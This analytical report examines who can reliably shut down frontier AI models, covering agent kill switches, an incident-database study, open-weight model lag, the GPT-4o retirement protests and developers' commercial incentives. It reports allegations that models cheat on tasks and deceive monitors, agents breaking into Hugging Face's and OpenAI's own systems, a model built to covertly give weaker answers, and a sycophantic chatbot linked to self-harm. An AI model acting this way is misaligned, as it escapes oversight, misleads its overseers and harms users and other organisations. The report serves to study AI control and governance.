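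That order covered conversations, but the weights of a disputed model may be evidence too. Bonta says OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and try to deceive the systems that monitor them, and the best way to test that claim is to run the models. If OpenAI erased the weights now, even for good safety reasons, the state could accuse it of destroying evidence. A judge could let a company keep one offline copy and erase the rest, but the company would probably have to keep that copy until the last appeal ended, which could take years.

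## The view that nobody reliably holds the power

Under each view so far, one party has the power to stop a model, but another could refuse, overrule the decision or carry on. A more pessimistic view is that nobody reliably holds this power, and Perez comes closest to arguing this.

The argument is strongest for AI agents. An agent combines a model with a separate program that carries out the model's instructions in other software, such as an email account or a payment system. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to other software, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program can still carry out instructions it has already received. The business using the agent can shut down the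 program, but the model keeps working for everyone else, and neither the business nor the developer can recall an email the agent has already sent.

None of the laws and policies that Perez surveyed obliges these companies to help each other stop an agent. Perez compares this with the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers contained it through a voluntary group. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* similarly notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut off at a single point.

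The law can also give the duty to act to a company less able to stop the system. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes over the provider's legal duties, including the duty to fix or withdraw the system. The company that trained the underlying model may still be running that model, and it keeps its separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

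### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied reported incidents to test whether anybody stops harmful AI systems in practice. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, which by May 2026 held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the reports on the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and what could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

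In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The table shows what happened in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

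Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to a "kill switch", were the rarest kind of intervention. Usually an institution stepped in. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, California's motor vehicle department suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

The 80% figure is better evidence that people rarely act in time than that nobody can withdraw a harmful product, because Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm while it was happening. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counted the incident as "no stop". In many incidents, such as a single crash or fake video, there may be little left to interrupt by the time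 anybody notices.

### Missing authority and missing switches

A stop was possible, at least in principle, in all 1,213 incidents, but the system wasn't stopped in 972 of them. In 340 of those, someone could have stopped it but didn't. The other 632 lacked something a stop required: in 506 (80%), it was the legal or institutional authority to make or compel a technically possible stop, and in 126, it was technology that nobody had built.

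One example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

These results support a weaker version of the view. The technical means of stopping the system existed in 87% of the incidents without a stop, counting both the 506 cases of missing authority and the 340 in which someone didn't act. In most of these incidents, somebody probably could have turned the system off, but nobody could make them do it.

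The pattern reverses for physical harm and for agentic systems. In cases where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in 92% of those involving economic harm, 90% involving societal harm and 83% involving informational harm, but only 20% involving physical harm. It was missing in 87% of cases involving ordinary tools and 14% of those involving agentic systems, where technology was usually what was missing.

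This result rests on few cases, though it seems worrying for frontier models, which increasingly work as agents. Only 35 of the cases involved agentic systems, and technology was missing in 30 of them. Those 30 included 15 vehicles, eight robots and six software agents, so the result mostly concerns machines that failed to detect a hazard in time. Chatbots are more common among the physical harms, where they account for 18 of the 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

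Agentic systems were also stopped more often than ordinary tools, in 32% of incidents compared with 18%. Perez doesn't know whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Either way, the difference is some evidence against the idea that people lose the power to stop machines as the machines become more independent.

The database contains only reported harms. A company that quietly stopped a system before it hurt anyone would probably not appear in it, so the true share of stops is likely to be higher. The two models that coded the incidents agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on what could have stopped it in only 60%. After correcting for chance agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models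 had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

The 80% no-stop rate holds up fairly well, since it was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The finding about missing authority is less certain, because Perez's rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap. Claude mentioned that rule in explaining 331 of the 506 cases. If all of those counted as technical gaps instead, the share in which authority was missing would fall from 80% to 28%. That is an extreme assumption. Perez's own check recodes only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models, and it lowers the share to 68%. Still, the finding depends heavily on whether the problem with deepfakes is that no law requires anyone to remove them or that no technology can reliably detect them.

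Very few of the incidents involved frontier models, so we can't use the study to estimate how likely a developer would be to withdraw one in an emergency.

### Models anyone can download

For open-weight models, the pessimistic view doesn't depend on statistics, because nobody can switch such a model off everywhere. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down its own download page but can't delete the copies on other people's machines. A court can forbid a named company to use the model, and cloud companies can refuse to host it, which would inconvenience people who can't afford the hardware to run it themselves.

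A government could ban the publication of new weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. A ban wouldn't affect models already released, and an American ban wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that publish the best open-weight models.

How much this weakens a shutdown of a hosted model depends on how far behind the open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general capability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

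Ergo scores at the level Claude Fable 5 reached when Anthropic released it on June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher, and its weights came out on November 4. Even if the US government had kept Fable 5 off the market permanently, anyone with enough computing power could have run a model at least as capable, on this measure, within five months.

The government was worried about hacking, though, where open models are further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. If that gap holds, open models should match Fable 5's hacking skills around the turn of the year.

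Even this estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can train their models to do well on public tests.

Stopping one hosted model therefore delays access to its abilities by some months. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that this delay isn't worth much. Krikorian says an export control works only on something that exists in one place, and Chinese companies released two strong open models in the same week as the June order, though Krikorian accepts that they may not have equalled Mythos. Krikorian writes that the order gained "friction and time" but took the models away from people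 who were using them to find and fix flaws.

One of Krikorian's own figures suggests that time is worth more than this. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had patched 97 of them. Krikorian says patching is the bottleneck. If so, maintainers needed a few more months before attackers got similar tools more than they needed another list of flaws, though the extra time would help only if somebody used it to patch.

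Similar open models also matter less when the danger comes from how one particular model behaves. If a popular chatbot is encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, turning it off helps those users even if they could download an equally capable model.

### Who stopped the break-in at Hugging Face

Even when a model's developer could easily stop it, the people being harmed may not know which developer to call. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 9 to July 13, 2026, according to Fortune's timeline (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and removed the intruders from its systems. When the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible, or even whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

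OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on July 19 led the company to investigate. On July 20, it linked the break-in to its own agents, 11 days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

Hugging Face could defend its own machines but couldn't stop the agents anywhere else. OpenAI could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't know they had attacked another company. Meanwhile, from July 13 to July 19, the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems.

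This is good evidence that the power to stop a model can be useless to the people who need it. But OpenAI began halting the tests on the day of the alert, so it doesn't show that the power was missing. Axios reports that OpenAI's staff must now pause an agent's activity after an alarm unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is easier to claim in hindsight, but detecting problems sooner is the right goal.

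The agents were part of an internal test, so OpenAI had relatively few places to look. A developer would probably take longer to find one criminal among millions of customers. If the attacker had been running an open-weight model, no developer Hugging Face called could have turned it off.

### The hosted model that did go off

Anthropic switched off a frontier model when it withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, which is the obvious objection to the pessimistic view. Officials knew which company to write to, and Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled the copies the public was using.

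A defender of the view could answer that one success doesn't establish reliability. Anthropic complied only when given an order of doubtful legality, which another developer might have fought in court. This is a fair reason to doubt that someone will always give the order in time or that every developer will obey, but a weaker reason to doubt that a hosted model will shut down once its developer decides to stop it, since developers routinely retire hosted models.

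The view holds for open-weight models but not for a hosted model whose developer is known and willing to act. Agents run jointly by several companies are an intermediate case, because stopping one part may leave the rest working and finding out who is responsible can take days. A hosted model can also become as hard to stop as an open-weight one if someone steals and publishes its weights. The developer could still close its own service, but it could not stop everyone else from running copies.

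## Whether public affection reaches those who decide

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but users may persuade it not to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then promised about a day later to restore it. When OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, users protested for weeks without changing the decision.

These two attempts are the best evidence so far on insulation, meaning how little public feeling can harm or benefit whoever decides. A perfectly insulated official could shut down a dangerous model even if the public loved it, but could also ignore people who had good reasons for needing it.

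### The first removal of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original ChatGPT. Its warmth came partly from its training. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, explains that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones users preferred. Unsurprisingly, the model flattered people, and some loved it. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw one update because it made the model so fawning that people posted its answers as jokes.

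On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no notice period. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression.

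Around noon in California the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that all paying users could select it by August 12. People on the free plan didn't get it back. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

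Paying users didn't get quite the same service back either. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This restricted access to the model in the conversations that many of its fans valued most.

### The second removal, and what stayed available

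On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. It said that most users had moved to GPT-5.2 and only 0.1% still chose GPT-4o each day.

GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* reported 21,900 signatures on one petition. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) demanded continued access to the model, publication of its weights and a signed apology. It also threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on February 13, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o on schedule.

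The campaign also objected that OpenAI had calculated the 0.1% figure by dividing by about 800 million users, most of whom were on the free plan and couldn't choose GPT-4o. This objection is fair, but the share is still small without those users. If one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, about 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day. They had to select it from a submenu for every new chat, so some who preferred it probably didn't bother. To Vima notes that even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

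Business customers and developers using the API kept GPT-4o for longer. In principle, a fan could keep using GPT-4o through another company's app, but it wouldn't be quite the same model. Wu explains that on February 17 OpenAI withdrew the API version that matched ChatGPT's, and that the newest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, when it appeared among X's trending topics, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). On October 7 a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of models it no longer develops, without the training data or methods. OpenAI wouldn't have to keep serving GPT-4o, and fans could keep it forever. But if OpenAI agreed, nobody could shut GPT-4o down again, including the people who think it is dangerous.

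### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the first protest through 1,482 English-language posts on X that used #keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of content it contained. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. More than half contained none of the ten.

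Lai also used word lists to test whether people who complained about losing a choice were more likely to talk about rights. Rights-based language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice and in 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of them. Grief and betrayal were about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice.

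The campaign's press release cites these figures as proof that users who lose their freedom to choose are twice as likely to join the resistance. The study can't show that, because everyone in it was already posting under the protest's hashtag. It shows how protesters argued, based on posts from only 381 accounts.

Wu covers a longer period, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts by content, and the checks on its sorting are still preliminary. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said that nothing could replace it. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to the model.

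Posting peaked around the February removal, not the August one. By this measure, OpenAI gave way to the smaller protest and held out against the larger one. The measure probably understates the August protest, much of which took place on Reddit without any hashtag.

### Why the protest worked only once

Several things changed between the two removals, and any of them might explain the different results.

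| Possible explanation | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of protesters | Large, especially on Reddit | Larger on X |
| Number of people affected | Most ChatGPT users, since GPT-4o was the default | The 0.1% who chose it each day |
| Paying status | Free and paying users lost the model; only paying users got it back | Everyone who lost it in ChatGPT was paying |
| Substitute | GPT-5, on its first day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
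| Lawsuits over harm | The first suit over a ChatGPT user's death came later that month | At least 13 |
| Notice | None | 15 days |

The number of protesters is a poor explanation because it would predict the opposite outcomes. Paying status explains who got the model back in August, but not why paying users lost it six months later. Money may still have mattered in August, as Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, connects the reversal to customers leaving.

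The number of people affected is a much better explanation. In August OpenAI changed the product for nearly everyone at once, and people who had never thought about which model they used noticed. By February most of them had been using other models for months. The remaining GPT-4o users cared more about the model, but they were few, and OpenAI could upset them without upsetting the rest.

The quality of the substitute probably mattered for a similar reason. On GPT-5's first day, the system that chose between its versions broke, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI says complaints about the loss of GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Many in the campaign still found them no substitute, but OpenAI only needed most users to be content.

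The lawsuits are the hardest explanation to judge. A California judge consolidated 13 suits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, thinks OpenAI should have acted sooner, and lawyers in these cases say their suits pushed it to act. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) alleges that the company knew from the start that the model was particularly dangerous.

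OpenAI's public announcement didn't mention any of this. But in internal meetings, officials said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to people who spoke to the Journal. That is good evidence that harm played a part. However, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini left ChatGPT on the same day, and they weren't at the centre of the lawsuits. OpenAI would retire an old model with few users even if it hadn't hurt anyone. The company had kept GPT-4o since August as an exception, and the harm may explain why it stopped doing so.

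The advance notice doesn't seem to have calmed anyone. Campaigners pointed out that 15 days fell short of the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised. But in August Altman had apologised only for removing old models suddenly, so OpenAI's announcement of a date in January didn't contradict that apology. The delay also gave staff time to work out how to break the news. The campaign alleges that OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to describe the move to a newer model as positive and safe, which would mean the company used the model people trusted to persuade them to give it up.

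The first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months and influenced its successors. It is much less clear whether that was good for users. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, while a recent lawsuit alleges that it coached another man towards suicide. Nobody has measured whether GPT-4o helped or harmed more people during those six months.

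A similar test is due on December 11, 2026, when OpenAI plans to retire ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode. It had planned to retire the feature in September 2025 but kept it after users complained. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* calls for another reversal. A voice feature isn't a frontier model, but the case involves the same company and the same kind of attachment, this time with a month's notice.

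### Replika, Soulmate and Character.AI

Users of Replika, a companion app that offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, went through this earlier. In February 2023, Luka, the company that makes the app, removed the chatbots' erotic role-play. Lai cites research in which users described the change as their companion's death. In late March, Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February, but not for newer users. OpenAI later did something similar, restoring the product for the customers it most needed to keep and moving everyone else off it.

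The company behind another companion app, Soulmate, shut down the whole service. Its users grieved too, and some tried to recreate their companions on other apps. They had much less leverage than Replika's users because they couldn't threaten to stop paying for a product the company had already decided to abandon.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for minors even though many teenagers were upset. In October 2025 it announced that people under 18 would lose access by November 25 and would be limited to two hours a day until then. Parents had sued the company after their children's deaths, the Federal Trade Commission was asking companies about companion chatbots, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Minors, who couldn't vote, made up less than a tenth of its users, according to the company.

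These cases suggest that public affection sways a company most when the company expects to keep selling to the people who are upset and has little to fear from anyone else. GPT-4o's defenders faced roughly that situation in August 2025. By February their situation looked more like that of Character.AI's teenage users, although OpenAI, unlike Character.AI, offered them a replacement.

### Users and the Fable 5 suspension

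Claude Fable 5 had been out for only three days when the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw it, so few people can have formed the kind of bond that GPT-4o's fans described. Even so, the petition *Restore public access to Claude Fable 5* argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify taking the model from everyone. It was addressed to "the U.S. government agency responsible" for the order, without naming the agency. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had known whom to complain to, and Altman had answered them on Reddit.

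There is little sign that users shortened the suspension. Mythos 5, which the public had never been able to use, came back before Fable 5. If public feeling had driven the government's decisions, Fable 5 should have come back first. What Anthropic offered in return also concerned security.

This doesn't prove that users had no effect. The talks were private, and officials rarely admit to yielding to a petition. The four members of Congress who wrote to the Commerce Secretary on June 18 may have heard from annoyed constituents. But they asked for the criteria behind the order, and the department kept the order in place for 12 more days.

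Anthropic responded much faster to complaints about the same model when the decision was its own. At launch, Fable 5 was supposed to recognise requests for help with developing frontier language models and quietly give less useful answers. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make these limits visible, as Willison (2026) noted on June 11, two days after the release. The company also planned to stop including Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions from July 8. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic extended access to July 12 after an online backlash.

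The company gave up little in either concession. It kept the limits on helping rival developers and gave subscribers only a few more days. Still, this is a better comparison than most, because the model and the users were the same and the events took place within about a month. The company reacted to users within days, while the government showed no sign of reacting.

### How public feeling could reach each decision-maker

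The table lists the main ways users' feelings could affect each person or body that might order or carry out a shutdown.

| Who decides | How users' feelings reach them | Insulation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer with many consumer subscribers, such as OpenAI | Cancelled subscriptions and public complaints | Low |
| A developer that sells mainly to businesses, such as Anthropic | Contract renewals, and complaints from programmers who use the model | Low to moderate |
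| A compute provider | Mostly through the developer that rents its machines | High |
| The US Commerce Secretary | Through the president and Congress | Moderate to high |
| The European Commission | Through the European Parliament and national governments | High |
| A state governor or elected attorney general | Elections | Low to moderate |
| A federal judge | Evidence and arguments in court | Very high |

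Users can punish a developer faster than they can punish anyone else, because they can cancel a subscription in a minute. Business customers are slower to leave but take more money with them, and they usually care about whether their products still work, not about the model's personality. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o fits this difference. The consumers who loved the model most got 15 days' notice, while companies using it through the API got another 11 months.

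Some people within a developer are better insulated from public pressure than others. The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors don't depend on its sales, and on safety questions OpenAI's directors must put the company's mission ahead of its shareholders' returns. But the chief executives usually make the first decision about a model, and they hear the complaints directly. During a livestream in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered all the others, and Altman remarked on how many there were.

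A compute provider has almost no direct relationship with the people who love a model. Most ChatGPT users couldn't say whose data centres it runs in, so they would probably blame OpenAI for an outage. That distance from users would make it easier for a compute provider to shut a model down, if it ever had a reason to.

The president appoints the Commerce Secretary, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the Secretary at any time. An angry user therefore has to persuade a politician who has many other things to weigh. Voters have even less influence over the European Commission, which the European Parliament approves for a five-year term and can dismiss only as a whole, by a two-thirds vote. Parliament is unlikely to do that over a chatbot. Voters elect governors and most state attorneys general directly, though a governor who is about to leave office has less reason to worry about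 them.

A federal judge with life tenure can ignore 20,000 signatures, but the test for a preliminary injunction requires the court to weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Someone who relies on a model because of a disability could give evidence for the developer, and the judge would have to consider it. The #keep4o campaign has tried to collect this kind of evidence, including through a survey of 604 GPT-4o users. Of those who used the model as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapist viewed that use positively. A court would give the survey little weight, because campaigners ran it and there is no sign that it sampled users at random. It would give more weight to careful testimony from a doctor.

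The people who decide are often users themselves, so they might develop affection for a model through their own use. US government agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, so some officials had a practical interest in its return. In October 2025, two federal judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to help draft faulty rulings, which the judges had withdrawn that July.

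But using a model doesn't always make people fond of it. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. Another employee advertised a mock funeral for it on the day of its retirement, according to the #keep4o movement. Staff who use the newest models for programming may find it hard to understand why anyone would grieve for an old one. Convenience is more likely than affection to influence officials and judges. If an agency's work stops when a model is shut down, it will hear about it from its staff immediately.

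### A loved model that is also dangerous

No case yet combines a widely loved model with an official finding that the model is gravely dangerous. GPT-4o had devoted users, but the concerns about it came from lawsuits, press reports and OpenAI itself, and no regulator ordered its removal. Officials acted against Fable 5 on national security grounds but published no technical finding. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model, so there is no earlier example either.

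Users' reaction to a shutdown would probably depend on the kind of danger. GPT-4o's alleged victims were mostly its own users, and some of the model's defenders could recognise themselves in the stories. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals endangers strangers, while its ordinary users see only a helpful assistant about to disappear. They may find the danger harder to believe, especially if officials keep the evidence secret.

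On the other hand, a credible official finding would give the developer someone else to blame and might win over people who would otherwise protest. Platformer argued after the August backlash that users deserve at least several months' notice before a model disappears, but it made an exception for a risk of catastrophic harm.

Affection may therefore matter most before any official has made a finding, when the developer has worrying but incomplete evidence and must decide whether to upset its customers. Altman said on that October livestream that GPT-4o was harming some of its users, but he also promised that paying adults could keep it for now, and they had it for another three and a half months.

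## Commercial pressure and customer dependence

Business customers can stop paying Anthropic when a model becomes unavailable. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay for what they use, according to Kahn. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not anyone uses its models.

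OpenAI has depended more on individual customers. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that people paying for ChatGPT supplied about 70% of its annualised revenue of roughly $13 billion. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then and the share may have changed, but this dependence helps explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users.

A short suspension wouldn't threaten Anthropic's survival. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than in the entire first half, and its cash at $131 billion before its November IPO. Slower growth would do more damage, because Anthropic has promised to buy so much computing power. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A developer that kept its best model off the market for months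 could therefore lose funding as well as sales.

### A flagship and an old model

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The cost of suspending a model therefore depends heavily on which one is suspended.

Suppose a developer's flagship model earns $40 million a day, one of its old models earns $2 million a day, and the developer suspends one of them for 30 days. If it suspends the flagship, 70% of the use moves to its next-best model at half the price. If it suspends the old model, 90% of the use moves to a newer one at the same price. In both cases, the rest goes to rivals, and a third of that business stays with them for another 300 days.

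These numbers are invented, but the halved price is realistic. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same amount of text, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

| | Flagship | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income over 30 days | $1,200 million | $60 million |
| Income kept through the developer's other models | $420 million | $54 million |
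| Lost during the suspension | $780 million | $6 million |
| Lost afterwards to rivals | $1,200 million | $20 million |
| Total loss | $1,980 million | $26 million |

The flagship earns 20 times as much as the old model, but suspending it costs 76 times as much. The old model's customers move to a better model, while the flagship's customers have to accept a worse, cheaper one or leave. More than half of the loss from suspending the flagship comes after it is back, because some customers have switched to a rival and stayed there.

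The example assumes that customers have had time to build on the flagship. One that had been out for three days, like Fable 5 in June, would cost much less to suspend. The 90% may also be too optimistic for an old model, since some customers stay with one because they have tested it thoroughly and don't want to test a replacement. But the general pattern is a problem for safety, because officials usually worry most about the most capable model, which is also the one its developer can least afford to switch off.

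### What the 19 days cost Anthropic

Mowshowitz's figures imply that Anthropic had revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or $127 million a day. Nobody knows how much of that Fable 5 would have brought in, because it had barely gone on sale and subscribers were due to get it at no extra charge until June 22. If Fable 5 would have supplied 10% of revenue, and its customers went back to Opus 4.8 at half the price, Anthropic lost about $120 million over the 19 days, or 1% of the quarter's revenue. If the share would have been 30%, the loss was about $360 million, or 3%. This rough calculation leaves out customers who went elsewhere and the computing costs that Anthropic saved.

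In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecaster FutureSearch left its estimate of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion, partly because Claude Code, the company's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order didn't cover. But it cut the chance of the planned IPO happening by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%, and lowered its pessimistic valuation from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the controls, FutureSearch estimated that half to three-quarters of this damage had been reversed.

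Traders Union's *Anthropic shutdown order hits pre-IPO share market* reports that a contract tracking Anthropic's expected share price on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, fell 3.7% after the order. The contract's price is not a very good measure of investors' confidence. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so any lasting harm to that confidence was probably small.

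The planned share sale probably made Anthropic more willing to settle with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials might turn the models off at will, could have hindered the sale. Commercial pressure usually gives developers a reason to resist a shutdown, but in June it also gave Anthropic a reason to obey, because a few hundred million dollars in lost sales was small compared with a delayed listing for a company that investors had valued at $965 billion in May.

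In its prospectus, Anthropic described the June withdrawal and warned investors that similar government actions could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warned of "material revenue losses" from a different event, President Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, writes that Anthropic also warned its related dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand more protection in their contracts.

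The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors, has the least financial stake in keeping a profitable model on sale. Its special shares carry no economic rights, according to Anthropic's filing.

### Landlords that own shares

A compute provider that hosts a model often also owns part of its developer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon's 14.6% of Anthropic was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4% about $147 billion at the price of the November share sale. Microsoft bought Anthropic shares at the same time. It also held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, though later funding rounds may have changed that share. At the time of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

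Cloud companies are paid in several ways for the same model. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by July 2033. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces also made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales.

If Anthropic suspends a model itself, Amazon and Google lose some fees, but Anthropic still owes them its committed spending, which applies "regardless of actual usage". A provider that cut Anthropic off would risk losing that spending too and would reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic, so few executives would do it without a very strong reason. If Anthropic's share price fell by the same 3.7% as the Hyperliquid contract, Amazon's stake would lose about $6 billion.

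Yet Amazon's large stake in Anthropic didn't stop it from taking its concerns about Fable 5 to officials in June. Amazon owed more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Its chief executive may not have expected a worldwide withdrawal, and Amazon sells competing models, so this wasn't necessarily a sacrifice. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's description of its cloud partners as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". These overlapping roles make it hard to predict what any of them would do in a dispute about safety.

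### Why customers can't switch overnight

Contracts do little to keep many of Anthropic's business customers from leaving, but switching takes work. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. One of them might be an insurer that uses Claude to read medical claims. Its programmers would have written long instructions to suit how the model tends to respond, and its software would be built to read answers in a fixed format. Staff would have run the model on thousands of old claims to learn which ones still need a person to check them.

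Another company's model might be just as accurate, but it would make different mistakes, so the insurer would have to repeat those tests. Its lawyers would also have to approve the new supplier before anyone sent it patients' records. This could easily take weeks. If thousands of other customers were moving on the same day, the rival might not have enough computing power to serve them all.

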